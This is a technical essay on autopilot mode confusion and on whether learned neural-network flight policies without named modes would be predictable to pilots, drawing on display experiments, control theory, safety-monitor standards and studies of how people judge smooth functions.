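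The display brought no significant gain when another instrument already showed what the pilot needed. One such scenario repeated the MD-88 climb as a descent. The researcher switched to vertical speed mode just before the aircraft should have levelled off, and it descended through its selected altitude. Pilots noticed this on the altimeter scale, and the new display reduced the average deviation by only 46 ft. When the aircraft suddenly pitched up on an approach, pilots with the display reacted 0.8 seconds later than those without it, which is within the normal variation in reaction times.

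Seeing the future path did not always help either. In a descent with an unexpected tailwind, the display showed that the autopilot would leave its path to protect the speed. Pilots reported the problem only 4.7 seconds sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and only one pilot appeared to use the prediction.

The display showed mode names as well as the path, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the pilots' opinions favour the path. At least half rated the green line and the drawing of the programmed path "very valuable", whereas the pilots had little interest in whether pitch or thrust was controlling the speed, which is the information PITCH and IDLE provide on the MD-11. However, some pilots in Feary's experiment missed those words when the new display left them out. One pointed out that controlling speed with pitch can lead to a tail strike, so a pilot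 needs to know when the autopilot is doing it.

Better displays have been slow to reach airliners. Mumaw writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a handful of redesigns reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but that the interfaces on the newest jets have changed little. He blames certification risk, training costs and the wish to let pilots move between aircraft types on the same licence rating. He proposes an add-on screen that shows graphically what the autopilot is doing and will do next. For now, the mode-based alternative to a learned policy would probably have annunciators more like the MD-11's original one than like either experimental display.

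### Explaining behaviour that has no label

Pilots sometimes understand automation behaviour that isn't labelled on any display. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written accounts of automation that worked as designed but did something unexpected, and asked why it had happened. They used answers from 178 pilots, each of whom considered three of five events. The study tested whether pilots could explain behaviour after the fact, which may be easier or harder than predicting it, but both depend on knowing how the system works.

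The pilots were best at explaining why an aircraft flew through the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn towards it, and 83% gave explanations that were all acceptable. An aircraft that approaches the beam too fast and at too large an angle will overshoot whether a pilot or an autopilot is flying, so pilots could draw on their own experience of flying by hand.

About half the pilots could explain two events with no equivalent in manual flight. In one, an aircraft kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude during altitude capture. In the other, the pilot selected a new heading just after take-off, but the aircraft continued straight ahead because the autopilot holds the take-off track up to a certain height. On most aircraft, pilots can't see this height on any display or change it.

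Success was lowest for events that depended on calculations inside the flight management computer. Only 29% could explain why an aircraft failed to follow a correctly entered change of runway, and 21% why a properly programmed descent missed its altitude restrictions.

Pilots with higher rank, more flying hours or more years of flying did not give measurably better explanations, even though the captains averaged 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. The source of a pilot's training in automation made no measurable difference either. A likely reason, suggested by Mumaw (2000), is that pilots learn a limited set of procedures without a framework for reasoning about the system. If so, more flying hours would give them practice in the same procedures but little insight into the rest of the system. The unequal experience of the groups in Feary's experiment would also matter less.

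Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave more correct explanations, and a statistical model using such ratings accounted for about 29% of the variation between pilots. Pilots who rated the system as both more complex and more predictable gave the best explanations of the missed altitude restrictions. It is unclear which caused which, since a pilot who already understands the system will find it easier to predict.

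### What a policy without names would take away

None of these experiments removed the labels altogether. Even the untrained pilots in Feary's experiment had PITCH, IDLE and the two targets on their display, so the experiments compared better labels with worse ones. The results suggest that pilots would lose rather little if a continuous policy removed labels like PITCH and IDLE, which name the means of control, but more if it replaced a display that named the behaviour itself. During the late descent, four of the nine untrained pilots could not work out the aircraft's behaviour from the means-of-control labels.

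A designer could put behaviour names on a learned policy but would have trouble making them accurate. Feary's team derived their eight names from written software, in which a late descent begins more than 250 ft above the planned path and sets a particular speed target. A learned policy may have no such boundary. It could fly in much the same way at 240 ft and 260 ft above the path, letting the speed rise gradually from 340 to 355 knots as the height error grew. If the display showed LATE DESCENT at 250 ft, the name would correctly describe the aircraft's position but would be a poor guide to its speed. Someone would have to check the name against many flights before pilots could rely on it.

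A predicted path would be easier to provide because it doesn't require names. A computer could run the policy forward in a simulation and draw the result, and the pilot would see an overspeed in advance, much as Vakil's pilots did. The prediction would be only as good as the simulated wind and aircraft, as with Vakil's display. It would also cover only the present instructions, so a pilot would need another run to see the effect of a different altitude.

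The training would be the hardest part to replace. If the 15-point gain in predicting the next behaviour was real, it came from teaching pilots rules that engineers had written, and a learned policy has no such rules. Instructors could instead describe what the policy usually does and show examples. That might be enough where the policy behaves regularly, even if pilots dislike what it does. One MD-11 pilot in the survey described the speed targets on approach as "Wrong, but predictable."

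Pilots already seem to follow some short manoeuvres in this way. Vakil concluded from informal interviews and cockpit observation that they don't keep a detailed model of transitions such as altitude capture. They know where the aircraft should end up and expect it to get there smoothly. The answers about the overshot radio beam suggest that this approach would work best where the policy is subject to the same physical limits as a pilot flying by hand, and worst where its commands depend on something the pilot can't see.

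## Does a learned policy without named modes still switch between behaviours?

A learned policy has no mode names for the pilot to misread, but the aircraft may still change abruptly from one behaviour to another, and the pilot would then have no name for the change. Some tasks require such switches under any controller, and training can produce others that the task doesn't require. The equipment installed around the network adds further switches.

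### Choices that force a switch

Suppose another aircraft is approaching head-on at nearly the same height, and the controller has to steer above or below it. With everything else equal, the right command is a climb at 1,500 ft per minute if the other aircraft is 50 ft below, and a descent at the same rate if it is 50 ft above.

Let y be the height of the controlled aircraft above the other one, so that π(50) = 1,500 and π(−50) = −1,500. A continuous function that takes two values also takes every value between them (the intermediate value theorem), so if π is continuous, its command must be zero at some height difference between −50 and 50 ft. At that height difference, the aircraft flies level towards the other one.

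The simplest such policy is a straight line, u = 30y. An aircraft that starts slightly above the other gets a slight climb command, which takes it higher and so strengthens the command. If it responded instantly, an aircraft starting 1 ft above the other would take about 8 seconds to get 50 ft above it. An aircraft starting 0.01 ft above would take 17 seconds, and the time grows without limit as the starting difference shrinks to zero. With 10 seconds to go, only aircraft starting within about four inches of the same height would fail to get 50 ft clear. A steeper policy would narrow that range, but no continuous policy can eliminate it.

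*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that if a physical system's later position depends continuously on where it started, the system cannot be sure of making a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. It must allow either in-between outcomes or unlimited time. The principle is named after the donkey that starves halfway between two equal bales of hay because it can't choose one. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop until they have chosen which side to pass, but an aircraft can't.

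Lamport showed that the problem remains even if the aircraft can turn as well as climb or descend, using the example of an aircraft that has to get past a balloon. One vertical plane runs through the balloon, across the aircraft's route, and another lies some distance before it. On the earlier plane is a rectangle of starting points, large enough that an aircraft starting on any edge passes the balloon on that side. The points where these aircraft cross the balloon's plane form a loop around the balloon. If the rectangle is shrunk to a single point, the loop also shrinks to a point without breaking, so at some stage it must pass through the balloon. Some starting point inside the rectangle therefore leads to a collision.

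Random disturbances don't remove the problem, because they are as likely to push an aircraft into the dangerous range as out of it. A special rule for undecided cases doesn't remove it either, because the controller then has to decide whether the rule applies.

The principle applies equally to human pilots and conventional autopilots. Lamport described a driver at a railway crossing who hesitates between the brake and the accelerator. A digital autopilot chooses by comparing two numbers, but the circuit that turns a continuous signal into bits can also be slow to settle. Computer designers allow it a little extra time, and the probability that it is still unsettled falls exponentially with that time. Forced choices are therefore no reason to prefer mode logic to a learned policy, but they rule out a policy that always responds smoothly and always avoids a collision.

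A designer could accept a jump at y = 0, where the command would change from −1,500 to 1,500 ft per minute, making y = 0 a switching boundary. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) notes that the best rule can contain jumps even in simple problems, and that a continuous network can't match such a rule closely everywhere. Its proof instead assumes the system has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump.

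Near a jump, sensor noise can make a policy switch back and forth between behaviours. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a policy to move a point around a circle to a target. The policy learned to go clockwise from the top half and anticlockwise from the bottom half. When the point started directly opposite the target, with a small error added to its measured position, the measurements kept switching between the two halves, so the policy kept reversing direction. After four seconds of simulation, the point was still near where it had started.

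In a second test, a vehicle moving forward at constant speed had to steer around an obstacle. It passed safely when it started 0.15 units to either side of the centre line, but hit the obstacle when it started on the line with measurement errors of up to 0.1 units. The policy in this test chose from five steering values, whereas the circle policy could use any value in its range, but both failed in the same way.

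De Priester and colleagues fixed this by dividing the space into two overlapping areas and training a separate policy for each. The controller stores which policy is active and keeps using it until the vehicle leaves that policy's area, so small errors near the centre line no longer reverse the steering. In the overlap, the same position can lead to a left or a right turn depending on which policy is active, so the controller now has two modes by the definition used here.

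Engineers who solve this problem by hand do much the same. In *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021), the control law includes a mode variable with three values, one for heading to the target and one for each way around the obstacle. Unlike in a learned policy, these modes are written down, so a display could show them. Memory doesn't remove the boundary that determines the first choice. A pilot watching an aircraft close to that boundary still couldn't tell which way it would go, but could rely on it not to switch direction a moment later.

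### Switching that comes from training

Training can also produce abrupt changes where the task allows smooth ones. The extreme case is bang-bang control, in which the controller switches only between its two command limits, such as full left and full right.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, used a result from control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle, to explain when this is the best strategy. Let the command a range from −1 to 1, and let σ measure how much a push in the positive direction would improve the future score. For systems in which the effect of a push is proportional to its size, the best command at each moment is the one that maximises

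σ·a − c(a)

where c(a) is the penalty for using the controls. The shape of the penalty determines whether the commands jump.

| Penalty | Best command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if σ is positive, −1 if it is negative | Bang-bang |
| Size of the command | 1 if σ is above 1, −1 if it is below −1, otherwise 0 | Full, off or full the other way |
| Square of the command | σ/2, limited to the range from −1 to 1 | Continuous |

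Without a penalty, σ·a is a straight line, so its highest point is always at one end. A tiny change in σ from positive to negative therefore reverses the controls completely. No cockpit instrument shows σ, so a pilot would have to learn from experience where the reversals occur.

Seyde's team tested four training algorithms on simulated robots. Policies usually draw each command from a bell curve that covers the whole range. The team replaced the curve with a choice between the two extremes, and the robots generally performed about as well. The ordinary policies also drifted towards the extremes without being made to, especially on tasks such as walking and running. When the team trained a two-command policy to copy an ordinary one, it did well on every task they tried except controlling the humanoid robot.

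The change of behaviour was clearer in one task, balancing a pole on a cart. The policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up, then near-zero commands to keep it upright. An observer could easily name these two phases, although nobody had designed them as modes.

Penalising large or rapidly changing commands made the policies smoother, but the four-legged robot scored lower on its original task, and its smoother movements were only slightly more robust to disturbances. When rewards were rare, ordinary policies sometimes learned to avoid the penalty by doing almost nothing. Designers of flight controllers still often include such a penalty. Training for Eschmann's quadrotor policies, for example, penalised every change in motor commands.

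How often a trained policy uses extreme commands depends heavily on the training method. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of commands that exceeded 95% of their limit in several simulated tasks. For a humanoid robot in a maze, the share was 0.7% with one method and 92.3% with another. An operator who knows only the task therefore has little basis for predicting whether the controls will move gently or swing abruptly between their limits.

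A simple cart shows what an observer would need to know. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained policies to bring a frictionless cart almost to rest at a target as quickly as possible. The best strategy is full thrust towards the target, then full thrust the other way to brake. If x is the cart's position relative to the target and v is its velocity, and full thrust produces an acceleration of 1, the textbook condition for starting to brake is

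x + v·|v| / 2 = 0

This has the same form as the altitude capture condition in the airliner that Degani and colleagues mapped. The autopilot's designers wrote that condition down and named the phase that follows it, while the cart's network had to learn an approximation of its own condition from rewards.

The learned policy took 31.6 time steps on average, compared with 30.3 for the best strategy. It also switched less sharply, using at least 90% thrust in only about a third of its steps. Shamass then changed the training to push commands towards the limits. Policies easily learned to use full thrust but had difficulty learning when to reverse it. One version used near-full thrust 99% of the time but reached the target from only 2% of the starting points, because it often pushed the wrong way.

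Aircraft controllers can switch too. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a flight controller that keeps learning as it flies. When large inputs pushed its network's output to its limits, small tracking errors produced aggressive commands and oscillations. The controller also switched back and forth during a ten-second period when its output was not at the limits, so keeping the output away from its limits does not guarantee smooth commands.

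Most of this evidence concerns commands to motors and control surfaces, which matter less to a pilot than where the aircraft goes. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's own inertia smooths out abrupt commands, and an aircraft's inertia would also smooth them to some extent. An elevator that moved back and forth several times a second might wear out early without making the flight path any harder to predict. A single reversal that turned a climb into a descent would matter far more, even if every other command was smooth.

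### Linear regions are not modes

Many learned policies are mathematically made up of separate pieces. The most common building block of modern networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. While the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear rule plus a constant. When a unit switches on or off, the network applies a different rule of this form.

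Two units are enough to fly a simple descent. Let e be the height above the target in feet, and let the commanded descent rate in feet per minute be

5·max(0, e) − 5·max(0, e − 300)

Above 300 ft, both units are on and the command is a steady descent of 1,500 ft per minute. Between 300 ft and the target, one unit is on and the descent rate falls in proportion to the remaining height. Below the target, both are off and the command is level flight. A pilot might well call these pieces vertical speed, capture and hold.

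However, these pieces differ from modes. A mode determines how the automation responds to the same inputs, so a pilot can't tell from the inputs alone which mode is active. In this network, the height alone determines which piece applies, so the pilot has nothing separate to track and can be wrong only about the rule itself. The command also doesn't jump at 300 ft, because both pieces give 1,500 ft per minute there and only the slope changes. The output of a ReLU network is always continuous, although it can change very steeply.

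In larger networks, the linear regions don't correspond to recognisable behaviours either, as far as anyone has measured. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 32 to 192 units to control four simulated walking, running and swimming robots. They counted how often each robot's path through the range of possible inputs crossed from one linear region to another.

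They expected training to create many more regions along the paths the robot used most, giving finer control there. But the number of crossings between regions along the final path rose by only about 50% during training. Regions were about as dense along paths produced by random commands as along the trained ones, and their number was roughly proportional to the number of units. A lunar lander task, their closest test to flying, gave a similar pattern. If regions were behaviours, doubling a network's units would about double its number of behaviours, even though it did the same job.

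The study covered two training algorithms and mostly repetitive movements, and it measured average density, so it could have missed a few important boundaries. Finding them all would be difficult. *AffineLens* (2026) cites a 2024 result that random sampling becomes exponentially worse at finding small regions as the number of inputs grows.

Cohan and colleagues point out that conventional controllers also often have linear pieces. In gain scheduling, for instance, engineers write different linear rules for different flight conditions, such as low and high airspeed. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves that a ReLU network can exactly reproduce any continuous rule made of finitely many linear pieces. A network could therefore fly identically to a gain-scheduled autopilot that has no jumps between its pieces. The difference for people is that an engineer chose the autopilot's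 pieces for a reason and can explain them.

The linear pieces of a learned policy sometimes combine into distinct behaviours. The policy in *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026), which is equivalent to a small ReLU network, swings a hanging pendulum up and then balances it. It uses different linear rules in different regions, and together they produce these two phases. An engineer might have written them as two separate controllers.

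Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, looked for such behaviours by computer in a policy that drove a simulated car out of a valley. The car can drive straight up the hill if it has enough energy, but otherwise must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. The researchers ran the policy from 100 starting points, recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and grouped stretches of the runs with similar activity.

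They found 17 groups when they used the recordings directly and 42 when they compressed them first. They preferred the 42 because many of the 17 mixed different behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. But the number of "behaviour modes" evidently depends on the method of analysis, unlike the number of modes in an autopilot's software. The car's position and speed fully determined the policy's command, so the groups are not modes in the sense used here.

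The most useful finding was that the policy was least consistent near the boundary between the two ways out of the valley, where an observer would most want to know which behaviour was coming. From one starting point near the boundary, the policy accelerated right as if to drive straight up, then went back to the left. Forcing the first command to the left saved five time steps. From another point, the policy delayed before driving up, and forcing it to accelerate right for three steps saved four. This inconsistency was visible because the car has only two inputs, which fit on a flat chart.

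*Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control* (2024) describes a way to switch a trained policy from one such behaviour to another by controlling its internal activity. If that worked reliably on an aircraft, a designer could offer the pilot a choice of behaviours, which would reintroduce something much like a mode selector.

### Memory that changes the response

Recurrent networks are common in the latest drone research because a single set of sensor readings often leaves out something important. Because these networks have memory, they can give different commands for identical inputs.

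*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in full:

a_t = π(I_t, I_g, a_{t−1}; h_{t−1})

Here a_t is the new command, I_t is the current camera image, I_g is an image of the view from the destination, a_{t−1} is the previous command and h_{t−1} is the memory. The network receives no measurement of position, speed or attitude. A single image can't show how fast the drone is moving, so two drones with identical views may need different commands. The memory can hold the information from earlier steps that distinguishes them.

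The same applies to the interceptor in *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), which receives the direction to an intruding drone but not its distance or speed. Its memory combines successive directions into an implicit estimate of the intruder's motion. If the intruder is straight ahead, the interceptor might turn left or right to cut it off, depending on which way the intruder has been drifting. An observer could probably predict the turn only after watching the last few seconds.

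Much of this memory replaces information that an airliner already has. The drone in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 64 memory units to estimate quantities such as its speed and its distance from the take-off point. An airliner measures both and displays them to its pilots. A network given those measurements as inputs would need less memory, leaving pilots less hidden state to guess at.

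Memory of the aircraft's own characteristics is harder to replace. The quadrotor network by Eschmann and colleagues stores this information in only 16 memory units. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a hovering quadrotor, the network quickly adapted to the added weight and held its height. It now responded differently to the same position and speed, although none of its inputs directly measured the weight.

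The researchers also tested whether they could interpret the memory with a simple formula. A weighted sum of its 16 values accounted for about 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio between simulated quadrotors, although nobody had trained the network to store that ratio. A display could therefore show at least some hidden state in terms a pilot would understand, such as "flying as if heavy". The researchers knew the correct ratios for their simulated aircraft, and a designer would need similar data to find and check such a formula.

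The controller's memory can also cause errors. Some of the real quadrotors slowly bobbed up and down, and the researchers reproduced the effect in simulation by delaying the speed readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the network uses changes in speed to estimate the effect of its commands, so late readings distort the estimate. A pilot could not explain the bobbing from the current position and speed alone.

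Hidden state meets half of the definition of a mode, because it changes how the controller responds to the same inputs, but it usually varies continuously instead of switching between discrete values. A recurrent network could, however, learn to store a discrete choice, such as passing an obstacle on the left, as de Priester's controller does by design. The aircraft would then have a true but unnamed mode that its designers might not know about.

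### Discrete states around the network

Even a smooth policy has to be switched on. In one test, Eschmann's team flew a quadrotor by hand at 4.5 metres per second and then pressed a button to engage the network. This cleared the network's memory and set it to hover at the quadrotor's position at that moment. The same stick movement or gust of wind would have a different effect before and after the switch, so "engaged" and "disengaged" are modes, and a pilot could mistake one for the other.

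Somebody also has to choose the task. The same quadrotor network can hold a position or follow a figure of eight, depending on the sequence of targets that other software sends it. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is holding position when it is about to start a figure of eight has made a mode error, even though the network has no modes. If one network flew all of an airliner's tasks, including climbs, approaches and missed approaches, its inputs would determine which task it performed, and the pilot would still have to know which one was selected.

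The most important switch is to a backup controller. The standards body ASTM (2021) describes the usual arrangement in its practice F3269-21, which remains in force. Its term for the part that engineers can't fully verify in advance, such as a neural network, is the "complex function". A safety monitor checks this function, the aircraft or both. If the function malfunctions or is driving the aircraft into an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and starts a recovery function. ASTM includes worked examples for a machine-learning autopilot and for neural-network flight control of an unmanned aircraft.

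In the notation used for mode logic, the complete system is

u = π(x) in normal operation

u = f_recovery(x) after the monitor has acted

which is the familiar u = f_m(x) with two values of m. Suppose a learned policy is descending near a mountain ridge and the monitor calculates that the aircraft will get too close. The recovery function then pulls the nose up. The pilot sees a descent turn into a climb without having asked for it, which is the kind of unrequested change that Woods and Sarter found most likely to surprise people.

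The system also needs a rule for handing control back to the policy. If it did this as soon as the aircraft cleared the ridge, the policy might resume its descent and trigger the monitor again. The designer can prevent this by keeping the recovery function active for longer, but then the aircraft can either climb or descend at the same height and speed, depending on whether the monitor acted a few seconds earlier.

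In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also lists alerting, override and recovery as parts of the human role. It expects evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions for which its makers have approved it. An aircraft can leave that domain while the network's commands remain smooth, so designers have to decide whether the system should then warn the pilot, hand over control or do nothing.

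The detailed European rules are still in draft. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them, according to Unmanned Airspace. A learned autopilot under a pilot's supervision would probably belong in the second group. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no person present. Consultation closed in August.

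A learned autopilot that followed this pattern could have far fewer modes than today's airliners have. Its pilots would need to know whether it was engaged, what task it had and whether the backup was flying, and an annunciator could show all three. Predicting a handover to the backup would be harder, because how close the aircraft comes to the monitor's limits depends on the learned policy, even though engineers write those limits and could show them on a display.

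## Is smooth behaviour easier for people to predict?

Even without mode names, a pilot can expect a smooth learned policy to give similar commands in similar situations. If it descends at 900 ft per minute when it is 300 ft above the selected altitude, it will descend at nearly the same rate at 310 ft. A pilot who has watched enough descents could then predict a new one by comparing it with earlier ones, without learning any rules. With mode logic, the comparison works only if the mode is the same too. Supporters of learned policies can therefore argue that smoothness makes mode names unnecessary.

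### What a small Lipschitz constant guarantees

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on "nearly the same". For a policy π, it is the smallest L for which

|π(x₁) − π(x₂)| ≤ L·|x₁ − x₂|

holds for every pair of situations x₁ and x₂. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) gives this definition for robot controllers. If the input is height in feet and the output is a descent rate in feet per minute, an L of 3 means that a 10 ft difference in height changes the command by at most 30 ft per minute.

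A pilot's prediction can fail because the pilot misreads the situation or because the pilot has the wrong idea of the policy. Let x be the actual situation, x̂ the situation the pilot perceives, and π̂ the pilot's picture of the policy. The pilot predicts π̂(x̂), while the controller commands π(x). Adding and subtracting π(x̂) splits the error into two parts:

π(x) − π̂(x̂) = [π(x) − π(x̂)] + [π(x̂) − π̂(x̂)]

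The first bracket compares the true policy in two situations, so its size is at most L·|x − x̂|. The size of the second bracket is the error in the pilot's picture, written here as ε. Therefore

prediction error ≤ ε + L·|x − x̂|

A small L can also keep ε small. Suppose the pilot expects the policy to do what it did in the most similar case they remember, which lies a distance r from the perceived situation. Their picture of what the policy does in the perceived situation is then wrong by at most L·r. If L = 3 and they remember a case every 50 ft, the nearest case is at most 25 ft away, so ε is at most 75 ft per minute.

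The guarantee holds only if x includes everything that affects the command. If the policy has hidden state, a pilot can read every instrument correctly and still be wrong about x.

A single L can also conceal large differences between inputs. A policy may respond gently to height and sharply to airspeed, and the value of L depends on how one weighs a foot against a knot. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds* notes that earlier work on humanoid robots typically applied the same limit in every input direction. Separate constants would tell a pilot more. If L₁ applies to height and L₂ to airspeed, and d₁ and d₂ are the pilot's errors in perceiving them, the bound becomes

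prediction error ≤ ε + L₁·d₁ + L₂·d₂

A policy's sensitivity can also vary between situations. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes a global constant, which limits sensitivity across all situations, from local constants, which limit it within small neighbourhoods of similar situations. It warns that enforcing a single global limit can keep a policy from reaching the best solution.

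A level-off shows why. If an aircraft slows its descent at a steady 0.05 g, the right descent rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining height. At 150 ft above the target, that rate changes by about 4.4 ft per minute for each foot of height. At 10 ft it changes by 17, and the figure grows without limit as the height approaches zero. A policy with a small L everywhere has to approach the last few feet more slowly. (For robots doing tasks such as kitchen work, *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports measured constants from about 0.2 to 15.)

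### The level-off in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. An aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft per minute towards its selected altitude. With mode logic, suppose the pilot is wrong about altitude capture in 2% of level-offs. On those occasions the pilot expects level flight while the aircraft keeps descending at 1,500 ft per minute, and on all others the pilot predicts the descent rate exactly. The average error is

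0.02 × 1,500 = 30 ft per minute

If the pilot understands a continuous policy perfectly (ε = 0) but misjudges the aircraft's height by 20 ft, the largest possible error depends on L. The middle row of the table uses the policy u = 30y from the example of two aircraft meeting head-on, where the pilot misjudges the height difference between them.

| L, in ft per minute per foot | Largest error from a 20 ft misperception |
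|---|---|
| 3 | 60 ft per minute |
| 30 | 600 ft per minute |
| 75 | 1,500 ft per minute |

At L = 75, a slight misperception can cause as large an error as mistaking the mode.

The 30 ft per minute for mode logic is an average, whereas the figures in the table are maximums. If the pilot misjudged the height by 20 ft every time, and the mistake always had its maximum effect, the policy with L = 3 would average 60 ft per minute, twice the average for mode logic. With a constant misjudgement of 10 ft, the two would be equal. An altimeter would normally prevent either mistake, so the bound matters more for quantities that pilots know less precisely, such as the wind ahead or the path of another aircraft.

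Passenger comfort keeps L small in an ordinary level-off. If the aircraft followed its commands exactly, a policy with L = 3 would slow a descent of 1,500 ft per minute at no more than about 0.04 g. With L = 75, the limit would be nearly 1 g, which no airline would accept.

However, a ride can be comfortable even when L is large. Suppose one aircraft starts just above oncoming traffic and another just below it. The first can climb gently and the second can descend gently, so passengers on both have a smooth ride. Comfort depends on how the commands change during one flight, while L compares flights that start from slightly different situations. A pilot needs that comparison to predict which way the aircraft will go.

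The bound also covers only the command at one moment. Over t seconds, a difference in height between two aircraft can grow by a factor of up to e^(Lt), with L expressed per second. An L of 3 ft per minute per foot is 0.05 per second, so a 20 ft difference could in principle grow to about 90 ft after 30 seconds. In a level-off, the difference shrinks to about 4 ft because both aircraft are heading for the same altitude. In the head-on case, it doubles every 1.4 seconds until the policy reaches its maximum climb rate. Smoothness therefore helps a pilot predict the flight path mainly where the policy makes nearby paths converge.

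### Small errors often or large errors rarely

The choice in the level-off example, between a controller that is nearly always a little off and one that is very occasionally far off, depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. Averaging the errors counts one error of 1,500 ft per minute the same as 25 errors of 60 ft per minute. Squaring the errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives large errors more weight.

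| | Mode logic | Continuous policy with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the prediction is wrong | 2% of the time | Always |
| Size of each error | 1,500 ft per minute | 60 ft per minute |
| Average error | 30 ft per minute | 60 ft per minute |
| Root mean square error | 212 ft per minute | 60 ft per minute |

Mode logic has a smaller average error than the continuous policy but a larger root mean square error. More generally, if an error of size e carries a penalty of e^α, mode logic has the lower average penalty when α is below about 1.2, and the continuous policy does when α is above it.

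For flying, a value well above 1.2 seems right. In ten seconds, an unexpected 60 ft per minute puts the aircraft 10 ft from where the pilot expects it, which hardly matters, but an unexpected 1,500 ft per minute puts it 250 ft away. Pilots can also use frequent small errors to correct their picture of the policy, but they get little practice with an error that occurs once in 50 level-offs.

People often prefer predictions that are usually exact, even if they are occasionally far off. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, showed 505 people two models making the same nine predictions. One model was exactly right eight times and wrong by nine units once. The other was wrong by one unit eight times and by eight units once. Although both models would earn participants the same bonus on average, 86.5% chose the one that was usually exact. In a second study,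 the bonus penalised squared error, so choosing the usually exact model cost participants money on average, but 87% still chose it.

Participants did give some weight to the size of errors. In a third study, 92% preferred a model that was always off by one to one that was exactly right in two of ten trials and off by four or eight in the rest. They seem to have cared most about the first unit of error and less about each additional unit. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, had already found this pattern in nine studies with 4,820 people.

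If pilots share this preference, they might call mode logic more predictable because they predict it exactly 49 times in 50, even if its rare surprises are more dangerous. The participants were members of the public judging a model's mistakes for small sums of money, so the preference may be weaker in people whose own safety is at stake. It is still a reason to measure the size of pilots' errors rather than rely on asking them which controller feels more predictable.

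### Which curves look predictable

The bound limits a pilot's error, but it doesn't show whether people find smooth behaviour easier to learn. *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on how predictable smooth functions seem to people. In the study, 47 people each saw 50 plots. Each plot showed between 10 and 50 points from a randomly generated curve, with one of three levels of smoothness and one of five levels of noise (the lowest was none). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well they thought they could predict a new point.

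| Property of the plot | Average correlation with the rating |
|---|---|
| Smoothness | 0.36 |
| Noise | −0.24 |
| Number of points | 0.06 |

Smoothness had the largest effect, and the effect of the number of points was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected smoothness to matter most, because it does for an ideal statistical learner. With enough data, such a learner's error is roughly proportional to

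(σ²/n)^((r−1)/r)

where σ² is the amount of noise, n is the number of points and r is larger for smoother curves. When σ²/n is 0.01, raising r from 2 to 4 reduces this quantity from 0.1 to about 0.03. To achieve the same with r fixed at 2, the noise would have to fall to a tenth of its level. A single point on a smooth curve says something about a wide stretch of it, whereas a point on a jagged curve says little about its neighbours.

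These results offer only limited support for the idea that smooth flight controllers are easier to predict. Participants rated their ability to predict the curves but never made a prediction, so they may have misjudged which ones they could predict. Each curve had one input and was shown whole, whereas a pilot sees a policy's behaviour one case at a time. The correlation of 0.36 is also modest, corresponding to about an eighth of the variation in the ratings.

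This study also uses "smoothness" to describe how jagged a curve is rather than how small L is, so a straight line is perfectly smooth however steep it is. A policy that changed its command by 75 ft per minute for every foot of height would look very predictable on a plot, yet a pilot who misread the height by 20 ft could misjudge the command by 1,500 ft per minute. The two ideas overlap for the roughest curves, because the study's most jagged type has no finite Lipschitz constant.

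The number of times a curve changes direction may also matter. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), 57 people rated how much mental effort various one-input curves required. The number of peaks and troughs accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings of 144 plots. These were again ratings, and everyone who gave them had passed a test of reading line graphs. The ratings suggest that a policy would be easier to follow if it always descended faster when it was higher above the target. A policy whose descent rate rose and fell several times on the way down could be harder to follow even with the same L.

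People also seem to look for simple parts in a curve. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016) generated curves by adding or multiplying up to three components: a straight line, a repeating wave and a smoothly varying curve. They compared 20 of these with 20 curves from a flexible generator that did not use such components, matching the two sets on several statistical measures. Fifty people rated the curves, and those built from simple parts received higher ratings for predictability.

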